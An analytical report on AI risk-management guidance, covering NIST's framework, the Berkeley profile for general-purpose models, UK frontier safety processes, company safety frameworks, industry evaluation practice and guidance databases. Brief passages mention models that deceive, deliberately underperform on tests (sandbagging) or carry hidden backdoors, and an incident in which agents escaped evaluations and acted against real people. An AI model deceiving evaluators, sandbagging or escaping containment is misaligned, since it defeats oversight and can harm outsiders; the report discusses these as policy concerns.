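Several of the other criteria are more about getting a text through a government agency than about helping its readers. This was sensible, since advice that NIST could not use would have reached fewer people. But no criterion requires evidence that a practice lowers risk. Hardly any measure against catastrophic risks could have met such a requirement in 2022, so including it might have left nothing to recommend.

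The ten-year horizon turned out to be too long. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST would update its guidance about once a decade, although they noted that it had revised the Cybersecurity Framework after four years. NIST's draft of version 2.0 of the guidance came just under four years after version 1.0. If they had expected this, they could have included more detail that would go out of date. They were also wary of detail because very specific instructions for one industry can be useless in others.

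The Berkeley team did not strictly apply the ten criteria for choosing passages. In principle a passage had to meet all ten, but the team describes the passages it chose as appearing to meet "many key criteria". It then asked reviewers and test users to check the text against the full list.

### What was ready and what had to wait

Barrett and colleagues drafted full guidance on four topics and put the others on a "roadmap", a list of topics to cover in later editions or supplements.

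| Drafted for version 1.0 | Left to the roadmap, or suggested for it |
|---|---|
| Identifying unintended uses and misuses | A supplement for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Including catastrophic risks in risk and impact assessments | A comprehensive set of controls for reducing identified risks |
| Protecting human rights | Measuring whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals |
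| Reporting risk factors and incidents | Measuring how general a system is, and whether it could improve itself recursively |

Misuse, for example, was a tractable topic because software security teams already had a method for listing "abuse cases", the ways someone could cause harm with a program. Barrett and colleagues adapted this method. They specify who should take part, including product developers, policy and ethics staff, and security experts. The team should look for misuse at every major stage of development, and again at important milestones or at least once a year. It should list every case it finds, with the main characteristics of each, which gives an auditor something to examine. This guidance meets all four conditions for being actionable: an actor, an action, a time and a record.

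The advice on catastrophic risks also borrows from information security, where NIST already had a five-level scale for rating the impact of threats, from "very low" to "very high". Barrett and colleagues kept the scale almost word for word, but changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could make the consequences for society severe or catastrophic. One factor is that many essential services might depend on the same model and fail together. Another is a badly specified goal. For example, a recommendation algorithm that maximises the time people spend on a website may learn to show them extremist content.

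No older field had a ready method for measuring whether an AI system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, or whether the system could speed up its own development. Putting the most tractable topics first therefore favoured risks that resemble familiar ones and postponed some that are specific to advanced AI. The postponed topics were openly described as important, but a company that read only the finished guidance could easily assume that the topics ready first were the most important.

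### From "do not ignore" to "are considered"

Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies not ignore a scenario just because they cannot measure its probability or consequences, "especially if the impacts could be severe or catastrophic". This wording comes from a revision of the paper that they made after the framework came out, so it may be later than June 2022, but the idea was already in their sixth criterion by then.

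The corresponding outcome in the finished framework is Measure 3.2. It begins "Risk tracking approaches are considered" and applies where risks are difficult to assess with current techniques or where no metrics exist yet. The two texts share the idea that a company should not drop a risk just because it cannot measure it. NIST also writes elsewhere in the framework that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

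NIST's wording is softer, though. Barrett and colleagues state a prohibition, while an organisation can achieve NIST's outcome by considering a way to track a risk and deciding against it. NIST also leaves out the emphasis on severe and catastrophic impacts. This makes some sense in a framework for every kind of AI, since a shop's recommendation system also has risks that are hard to measure, but it removes the reason the Berkeley researchers cared about the point.

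NIST's version is better in one respect, because "tracking" suggests an activity that leaves a record, whereas "do not ignore" leaves open what a company should do instead. Barrett and colleagues mention a risk register, a company's list of its known risks, as one way to track risks.

NIST may have adopted the Berkeley recommendation in a weaker form, but it could also have drawn on other sources. The timing is consistent with Berkeley's influence, since NIST released its second draft in August 2022, two months after the paper, and accepted comments until 29 September (Mitchell, 2022, *NIST releases latest draft of risk management framework for artificial intelligence*). But others had made the same request. Barrett and colleagues quote a submission in which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre asked NIST to address situations where risk cannot be measured. NIST's own 2021 concept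 paper had already mentioned events with a low probability and severe consequences.

The revised paper doesn't settle the question either. Its footnotes match the recommendations to parts of the finished framework, but it says only that the recommendations "could be" a way of putting those parts into practice. The two are similar, but the documents don't show where NIST got the idea. It is easier to document NIST's borrowing from other texts. For instance, its playbook cites a 2023 paper on trustworthy AI by Jessica Newman, one of the Berkeley authors.

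### A profile for the most capable models

The largest item on the roadmap was a "profile", a set of practices that adapts a general framework to one kind of technology or problem. NIST had already published profiles for its Cybersecurity Framework, including one on ransomware. In 2022 Barrett and colleagues suggested that NIST write one for general-purpose AI. They argued that the extra work would fall mainly on the few developers of the largest models, while the many companies with small, specialised systems could ignore the profile.

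The Berkeley group then wrote such a profile itself. Version 1.0 appeared in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025, from Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. It follows the structure of NIST's framework, with more specific guidance under the individual outcomes. Nine steps have high priority, and the authors regard them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

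1. Check or update the other eight steps before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risk work that the organisation has the information and ability to do, or can do much better than others (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds for how much risk is tolerable (Map 1.5).
4. Identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
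5. Identify whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).
6. Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
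9. Report risk factors to regulators, users, affected communities and the companies that build on the model (Govern 4.2).

Step 7 turns NIST's phrase "are considered" back into an instruction. Step 2 addresses who should test a model for dangerous abilities, which general guidance can easily leave unresolved. When one company trains a model and another uses it to build a medical chatbot, each may assume that the other has done the testing. The profile assigns the job to the company with better access and skills. For most dangerous abilities that would be the original developer, though the chatbot company knows more about its patients.

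According to its list of changes, version 1.1 mostly adds material. It covers more risks, including models that deceive people, models that deliberately do badly on tests of hazardous abilities ("sandbagging"), and hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove. It says more about red teaming, auditing training data and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also adopts actions from NIST's July 2024 profile on generative AI. Most references to AI "systems" now say "models", because the guidance is mainly for companies that train models rather than those that build products with them.

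Version 1.1 still left guidance on AI agents to a future edition. By October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA were writing about incidents involving agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

The profile has three companion documents, including a short introductory guide and a mapping of its guidance to standards and regulations. Version 1.1 added the final text of the EU's AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, to the mapping. A company can use the mapping to see which other texts its work on the profile may help satisfy. The mapping has no legal force, so a developer that has followed the profile still has to check its duties under the act itself.

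The third companion document describes a trial of the draft guidance on new foundation models. It is called a "retrospective test use" because the profile was applied to models that already existed. Such a trial can expose instructions that are unclear or impossible to follow, but it cannot show that using the profile from the start would have led a developer to make a safer model. Showing that would require following developers as they used the profile and comparing their results with those of developers who did not.

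### Would two auditors agree?

Step 3 is a good test of how actionable the profile is, because the decision to release a model may depend on it. In the executive summary, the step reads "Set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks". The organisation that develops the model sets these thresholds, though the step does not name a post within it. Under Step 1, this happens before each major decision on development or deployment. Map 1.5 calls for a documented risk tolerance, and Barrett and colleagues add that developers should document which controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did. They want much of this published, for example in system cards, the reports that developers release with their models. Sensitive details, such as security vulnerabilities, can go to auditors instead.

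Suppose that a developer wants to release a new model and has to decide whether the risk of someone using it to make a biological weapon is tolerable. The profile's summary contains no formula for this. In the playbook, NIST describes a typical one:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

The developer rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them to get a score, and decides in advance not to release a model if any risk scores 8 or more. Its staff give the weapon scenario an impact of 5, the maximum. They rate the likelihood at 1, because a red team spent a week on the model and got no useful help from it. The score is 5, and the company releases the model.

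Two auditors examine the case. Both find that the threshold existed before the decision, that a senior manager signed it and that the staff multiplied correctly. Based on the paperwork, they agree that the company carried out the step.

They disagree about the likelihood. One accepts the rating of 1. The other thinks a week was too short and notes that the red team never tried retraining the model to remove its safeguards. This auditor rates the likelihood at 2, which doubles the score to 10 and puts it above the threshold. Both have followed the profile's wording, but only the first would approve the release.

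Multiplying impact by likelihood also gives a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 the same score as a trivial harm with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 5. The numbers are only ranks, so a likelihood of 2 may stand for something a hundred times as probable as a likelihood of 1 but only doubles the score. NIST allows other methods, including qualitative scales and simulations. A company worried about catastrophes would do better to set a separate limit for each level of impact.

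Two competent auditors would therefore probably agree on whether a threshold exists, when the company set it and whether there is a record. They could easily disagree on whether the model stayed below it. More precise wording would remove much of this disagreement without putting a number into the guidance:

Before testing begins, the executive responsible for the release signs a document that specifies the tests, the time and tools available to the testers, and the results that would stop the release.

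With this wording, both auditors would read the same result in the same way. The second auditor could still call a week too short, but that would be a criticism of the company's plan. The company would also find it harder to reinterpret a bad result after seeing it. Neither auditor could use the wording to decide whether the threshold was strict enough. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST's framework leaves that decision to the organisation, here the company that wants to release the model.

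## The United Kingdom's guidance and the company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The British government also left companies to decide how much risk was too much, but before hosting the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, it encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Outsiders had little to compare these policies with, since the first safety framework was only weeks old. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the summit, was meant to help readers understand what a good policy might look like and to give companies ideas for writing one.

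### A menu of nine processes

The government collected practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society groups were still discussing. It sorted them into nine processes:

1. Responsible capability scaling: deciding in advance which risks call for which safeguards, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready
2. Model evaluations and red teaming, by the company and by outsiders
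3. Reporting and sharing information about models
4. Security controls, including protection of the model weights
5. A way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks
7. Research on the risks of AI
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse
9. Controls and audits of training data, for example to remove material that could give a model dangerous abilities

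Many leading companies had already promised to do numbers 2 to 7 in July 2023. The government added the other three.

The UK government called its guidance a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and it neither required nor suggested any particular combination of policies. It warned that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable and that valuable ones were missing. It also encouraged anyone who wanted to act on the text to take legal advice first.

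These caveats let the government include untested ideas, but they made it hard to hold any company to the list. A company that watermarked its images and paid people for finding bugs, but had no plan for dangerous models, could say that it had adopted two of the nine processes. The Berkeley profile avoids this problem by marking nine of its steps as a minimum.

The government wrote more firmly in the chapters than in the introduction, where it told companies that they could ignore the advice. It said developers should give outside evaluators enough time, let them fine-tune the model, and give them a version without safeguards, because users may find ways around them. Much of the advice was fairly actionable, because someone could check whether a company had done each of these things.

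### Responsible capability scaling, step by step

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea behind the first process in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By the next month, the UK government had turned the idea into seven practices for any frontier developer.

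Suppose that a company is about to train a model that may be good at breaking into computers. If it followed all seven practices, it would do roughly this (the tests and numbers are invented):

1. It assesses the risk before training, using results from earlier models and experts' forecasts. It repeats the assessment after important changes, such as giving the model new tools.
2. It sets a threshold. The government's example is a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. The company turns this into a test: the model must not be able to break into more than four of ten practice networks. To leave a margin, it already acts when the model breaks into two.
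3. It commits in advance to safeguards at that threshold, such as offering the model only to vetted customers. Once they are in place, it assesses the remaining risk.
4. It fits the safeguards to the stage of development. The weights may need strong protection before even the company's own staff use the model, and small, reversible releases come before large or irreversible ones.
5. It prepares to pause training or restrict access if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and it warns customers that this could happen.
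6. It informs the government when the model reaches the threshold and again before release. It also shares its methods with other developers.
7. Its board approves the policy, named people answer for key decisions, and outsiders verify that the company does what it promised.

The second practice is the hardest. The government wanted thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached them. It also conceded that evaluation was too young a science for any set of tests to detect every risk reliably, and suggested that companies also consider forecasts and unexpected findings. That is sensible, but it means that if the model breaks into only one practice network but uses a technique that nobody had foreseen, two observers may well disagree about whether the company should pause.

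The government let companies decide how strict a threshold should be, but suggested that they consult outsiders, including public authorities, because the risks a developer creates often fall on other people. It mentioned one possible criterion, which was to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase used in British workplace safety law.

### Twelve published frameworks

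At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the leading developers had now publicly promised to take an option that the British government had declined to recommend less than seven months earlier. Four more companies joined later.

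The government's new testing body, the AI Security Institute, then helped companies work out what to write. In September 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it announced a conference on safety frameworks. Its 2025 paper *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sorts current thinking under three headings: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance.

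METR compared three frameworks in August 2024. By December 2025 it counted 12, so eight of the 20 signatories still had none that METR recognised. (California has since made publication a legal duty for large developers.) METR looked for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| Updating the policy | 12 | |
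| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every company includes accountability and updating, but these are among the easiest elements to promise, and METR describes them as "intentions". The rarest element, drawing out what a model can do, matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a company that doesn't do this may never notice that its model has crossed a threshold.

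The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are serious but need quite different tests. A count of 12 therefore overstates how much the companies agree.

Companies that address the same danger set similar thresholds. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's is "meaningful" help for novices, G42's is enabling someone with only introductory biology experience, and one of Microsoft's is a "meaningful uplift" for people of medium skill.

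These thresholds fall short of what the British government had asked for. Observers can disagree about what "significantly" and "meaningful" mean, and ISO and IEC would not accept such words in a requirement. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement while people are still learning how to assess these risks. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check these more easily, but like scores on ARC-AGI-3, they can lose their meaning within months.

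### What companies changed afterwards

Companies have used their right to update the frameworks both to expand and to loosen them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers in version 3.0, from September 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The same update allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would have to announce it publicly.

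Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Its main reason for dropping the commitment was that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates this change.

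Anthropic may be right about what would happen if it paused alone. But the same reasoning undermines every voluntary promise to pause, since such a promise only matters when keeping it would hurt the developer, and competitors will usually be close behind. A rule that bound all developers would not have this weakness.

### How the industry writes guidance

Developers also write guidance together, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. For the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, its staff interviewed safety experts at the member companies and held workshops with them. They arrived at six recommendations:

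- Involve experts on the danger in question in designing and interpreting the test.
- Test the complete product with its safeguards as well as the model underneath.
- Consider measuring "marginal risk", meaning how much the model adds to what people can already do, for instance with a search engine.
- Ask for the same thing in several ways, because small changes in wording can change the result a great deal.
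- Test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks.
- Publish some of the test questions and keep the rest secret.

The last recommendation shows what practitioners can contribute. Outsiders cannot judge the test if a company publishes none of the questions, but if it publishes all of them, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer from memory. Publishing a sample largely solves both problems.

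In a longer report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum describes three methods for finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities. They become more expensive and, in general, more informative:

1. **Relative capability assessment.** The developer compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that it judged safe enough to release. If the new model is consistently weaker, it may need no further tests.
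2. **Bottleneck assessment.** Experts identify a skill whose absence stops most people from causing the harm. For biological weapons this might be laboratory technique. The developer then tests whether the model can make up for the missing skill.
3. **Threat simulation.** Novices work through a safe imitation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and the developer compares how often they succeed.

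Each method can mislead. A relative assessment depends on the verdict about the earlier model, so a mistake there can carry over to every model compared with it. The Forum acknowledges that simulations need enough participants. Suppose 10 of 40 novices succeed with the model, and 4 of another 40 succeed without it. The model may have more than doubled the success rate, but by the usual statistical standard the difference could still be due to chance. A developer could then accurately report "no significant effect" even if the model is dangerous.

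Companies may write rules that suit them. None of the six recommendations on evaluations would stop a member from releasing anything. The report on capability assessments draws mainly on members' practices and leaves out assessments by third parties. It also says that any method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions may be equally valid, so a company could defend almost any careful procedure. The advice on marginal risk is reasonable when a model is compared with a search engine, but it is convenient for companies when the model is compared with other AI models, because each new model may add only a little risk beyond the last one while the total risk keeps growing.

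Companies can reply that nobody else has the knowledge to write this guidance, though that argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. They test unreleased models constantly and have learned, for example, to check whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability, refuses to answer or is deliberately underperforming. An outsider writing the same guidance would probably have missed some of this. But METR came up with the idea of safety frameworks from outside the companies, and the British institute has tested frontier models for three years.

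Knowing how to measure a danger gives a company no special authority over how much of it the public should accept. Industry bodies are therefore well placed to write guidance on how to run a test, but poorly suited to deciding which result should stop a release.

### The institute's own guidance in 2026

Governments have meanwhile begun to write their own guidance on testing. In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed their first joint document on best practice in evaluation, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), was founded in 2024 and includes the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya. At a meeting in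 Seoul, its members also discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents.

One of these problems became urgent in August, when the British institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people. Agents escaped from several organisations' tests that summer. The institute paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor evaluations in real time and reassessed how it designs them, so that it could resume most of the work. It published an account of the changes, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), partly to help others doing similar work.

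On 12 October the institute published a broader statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Prime Minister had earlier committed the country, in a speech at the United Nations, to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute says that rapid progress has "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It wants to work with developers and others on new technical practices and controls, and to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

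The institute added that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, a caveat similar to those the government made in 2023. But the purpose of the text had changed. The 2023 document listed what various people were doing or proposing and left readers to choose, while in 2026 the institute drew on its own tests to set out the practices it considered most urgent. It also said these practices could become formal standards, which the 2023 document had mentioned only as work that others were doing.

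Formal standards are slow to produce, though. Ballots and comments alone take most of a year at ISO and IEC, and the institute complains that practices are already behind.

### What lasted from the 2023 list

Events since 2023 have been a fairly good test of the government's nine processes. The table sets these processes against the company frameworks that METR compared and the texts of 2026.

| Process in 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
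|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Lasted. Nine of 12 frameworks have capability thresholds, though some promises to pause are weaker |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Lasted, and now has international guidance. Advice on containing the model during a test was missing |
| Reporting and information sharing | Partly taken up. The United Kingdom still has no mandatory incident reporting |
| Security controls | Lasted. Eleven of 12 frameworks protect the weights |
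| Vulnerability reporting | Not one of the elements that METR compares |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Not one of the elements that METR compares |
| Research on risks | Not one of the elements that METR compares |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Lasted. All 12 frameworks have safeguards for deployed models |
| Controls on training data | Not one of the elements that METR compares |

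Safety frameworks deal mainly with severe risks, and a company may well handle watermarks or bug reports in another policy, so the four processes outside METR's comparison have not necessarily failed.

The 2023 text is most dated in its account of where harm comes from. The UK government knew that a model could be dangerous before release, but it focused mainly on theft and leaks and only briefly mentioned harm from internal use. The chapter on evaluations advises companies to give outside testers access through an interface so that nobody can copy the weights, but it includes nothing about preventing the model under test from attacking other people's computers. The guidance also treats internet access as something a company might add to a model at a later stage of deployment. In the British institute's incident, agents had internet access during the test because an attacker would have had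 it too.

The government also suggested that before a large training run, a developer should explain to the authorities why the run was safe enough, and update this information at each checkpoint. Almost three years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argued that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The eventual aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes its guidelines as early ones and is working on a framework to codify them.

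The 2023 text also recommended reporting incidents and near misses whether or not the company had released the model, so the reports would have covered escapes from tests. The list contained several of the right ideas but did not rank them, so a company reading it in 2023 could not have known which ones to work on first.

### Parliament's case for legal powers

After the summer's incidents, several parliamentary committees questioned whether voluntary arrangements were enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, put the question to the AI minister on 4 September in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for immediate action, mainly because of discrimination, threats to privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It also objected that developers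 can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

The business committee went furthest on frontier models. It opened its inquiry in October by hearing from employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of four large developers (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which identifies ten gaps in British arrangements.

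The government's voluntary advice of 2023 had already covered eight of these gaps: risk thresholds, access for outside testers, independent verification, controls during development, safety evidence before release, incident reports, stopping a dangerous deployment, and caution about irreversible releases. The nine processes do not cover the other two, liability and protection for whistleblowers. The committee and the 2023 government thus largely agree about what developers should do, but differ over whether anyone should be able to compel developers to do it.

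The committee praises the institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. In its view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. It concludes that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. NIST, the 2023 list and the company frameworks all leave that decision to developers. The government would still have to set the limits, and the committee counts the lack of defined thresholds as the first gap.

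A recent interruption showed that voluntary access is fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked frontier companies in September to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A British statute might not have prevented this, because the companies are based in the United States and would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments.

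Part of the case for staying voluntary is that, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it has much less influence over how a company in California trains one, and nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) after its release. Engineers may also speak more openly to a tester who cannot fine their employer. Cooperation has produced results, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

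The pace of technical change is the other consideration. If Parliament had written the government's 2023 advice on evaluations into law, developers would have been legally required to protect the weights during tests but not to contain the agent. This is a reason to keep technical detail out of statute, but hardly a reason to oppose powers to see a model, demand an incident report or halt a release. The powers to obtain information are the easiest to justify now, because they do not depend on knowing which safeguards work. The committee wants regulation that can adapt as the technology changes.

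The government has so far relied on persuasion. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham asked companies to work with the institute on these standards, but announced no legal power to make them do so.

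## Merging thousands of recommendations, and what is known about whether they work

The British list of 2023, the Berkeley profile and NIST's framework overlap a good deal. A company that wanted to follow all three, along with some of the dozens of other guides to AI, would first have to work out which recommendations give the same advice in different words. Researchers at Georgetown University, MIT and a group called the AI Standards Lab have done much of this sorting. Their databases are a good record of what people recommend, but contain little evidence that the recommended practices reduce risk.

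### From 7,741 recommendations to 258

The largest merger comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, combined 52 documents from governments, standards bodies, industry associations, universities, think tanks and companies. In outline, they took four steps:

1. They collected the documents and extracted 7,741 separate recommendations.
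2. They merged the ones that overlapped, using a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods.
3. They sorted the resulting 258 recommendations into 34 topics under five headings: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response.
4. They validated the finished framework.

Each merged recommendation therefore replaces 30 originals on average. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"*, an organisation would otherwise need at least seven existing frameworks to cover the same topics. Many of the 258 are ordinary advice on things like passwords, backups and locked doors. So CSET gives each one an "AI score" for how much of its content comes from guidance written specifically for AI. A bank with a good security department can use the score to find the recommendations that are probably new to it.

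Suppose one guide recommends blocking outgoing connections from AI agents, another recommends giving software no more access than its task requires, and a third recommends testing models on machines without internet access. A merged version might be "Limit the networks and systems that a model can reach." This is short and covers all three, but it omits the stricter rule that tests be run without internet access.

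A merged text is easier to judge if readers can trace each item to its source. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a smaller project on AI in transport, reduces 154 items from three frameworks to 12 controls and keeps the identifier of every original. Its two controls on risk management draw on the requirements on risk and continual improvement in ISO/IEC 42001, the risk management duties in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, and the risk functions of NIST's framework. The same control thus combines a requirement that an auditor can check, a legal duty and a voluntary outcome. A company that saw only the merged wording could not tell these apart. *UGAF-ITS* reduces this problem by listing procedural duties separately, as extensions, when they do not fit the common control.

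*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), CSET's second report, breaks the 258 recommendations into steps for daily work. The researchers first split each recommendation into pairs of an action and a subject. Recommendation IT.1, for example, is that an organisation should articulate its mission, develop a strategy, and align its IT initiatives and systems with its goals. This yields four pairs: "articulate mission", "develop strategy", "align IT initiatives" and "align systems". All 258 recommendations yielded 814 pairs, which the researchers grouped into 232 steps. For each step they give the stage of adoption, the level of the organisation, the teams probably involved and further reading, drawn from more than 1,200 resources.

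This supplies an actor, an action and a time, which are three of the four things that make guidance actionable. The fourth is a record that would let an outsider check the work, and the guide's questions (what, when, where, who, how and why) do not cover it. IT.1 could also apply to a business that has nothing to do with AI, and it is hard to imagine anyone testing whether it makes AI safer.

### MIT's 831 mitigations

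MIT's database is narrower. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) draws 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including the British list, the Berkeley profile and a draft of the EU's code of practice. It includes only actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk.

The researchers gave each item an identifier, a name and a description, using the original wording where they could. They first grouped the items from four documents, trying several ways of sorting them, such as by the actor responsible or the risk addressed. The most items fitted when they combined two schemes, sorting by the stage of a system's life and by whether a measure changes the technology or people's behaviour. They then did three rounds of trying the categories on further documents and adjusting them. In the end 815 items fitted and 16 did not.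 Those 16 included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which is a condition of an organisation more than something it can do.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory | Smallest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing, 127 | Staged deployment, 8 |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management, 125 | Protections against conflicts of interest, 8 |
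| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure, 44 | Access for third parties, and users' rights, 19 each |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering, 38 | Model alignment, 9 |

Two of the 23 subcategories, testing and risk management, contain 30% of all the items, partly because both terms are broad. The items under risk management range from a formal method of safety analysis to more careful checks when buying AI products. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the project's earlier draft, warns that an organisation could do almost any of these things and claim to be managing risk.

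Model alignment, which covers technical methods for making a system follow human values and intentions, has only nine items from five documents. The draft highlights this because the topic is fundamental to catastrophic risk. The count is probably low because the 13 documents mostly advise organisations on procedures, while alignment methods appear in research papers. It may therefore reflect the choice of documents more than neglect of the topic.

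The project also tested whether AI could do the sorting. AI assistants using models from the first half of 2025 missed some mitigations, combined others and invented a few that were in none of the documents, so people checked every entry by hand. Current models would probably do better, but a team using them would still need to check a sample of the results against the original documents.

### Text that a standards committee can copy

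The AI Standards Lab wrote its catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), for people who draft standards and codes of practice. It lists sources of risk from general-purpose AI and measures for managing them, covering a model's development, testing, release and later use. MIT's draft praises the catalogue for linking measures to the risks they address, which many of the 13 documents do not do.

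The catalogue is neutral between legal regimes because laws on AI differ in their categories and thresholds. Each entry describes a measure without specifying who must use it or when. In one entry, developers' processes for collecting and labelling data "can be documented in detail". A committee can change "can" to "should" or "shall", and a legislature can require the documentation from whichever companies it chooses. The catalogue's neutrality has limits, because Gipiškis and colleagues took their terminology largely from the EU's AI Act, and the need for standards under that act prompted much of the work.

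They also put the catalogue in the public domain, so anyone may copy the entries into another document and change them without attribution. A committee that wants to paste a paragraph from a journal article or another organisation's standard normally needs the copyright holder's permission. Without it, members have to reword the passage, which takes time and can alter the meaning. Gipiškis and colleagues did the rewording themselves, avoiding significant pieces of other people's text, and mostly left out measures that ISO and IEC standards already cover.

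Published research often shows that the measures labelled "experimental" have an effect, but their drawbacks are not yet well understood. For a committee deciding between "should" and "shall", this label is more useful than knowing how many other documents recommend the measure.

### What a count can establish

Someone revising a guide can use databases like these to check whether it omits a subject that most others include, or to find several versions of a recommendation and choose the clearest. Saeri and colleagues found, for instance, that 12 of their 13 documents cover testing and auditing but only three cover conflicts of interest.

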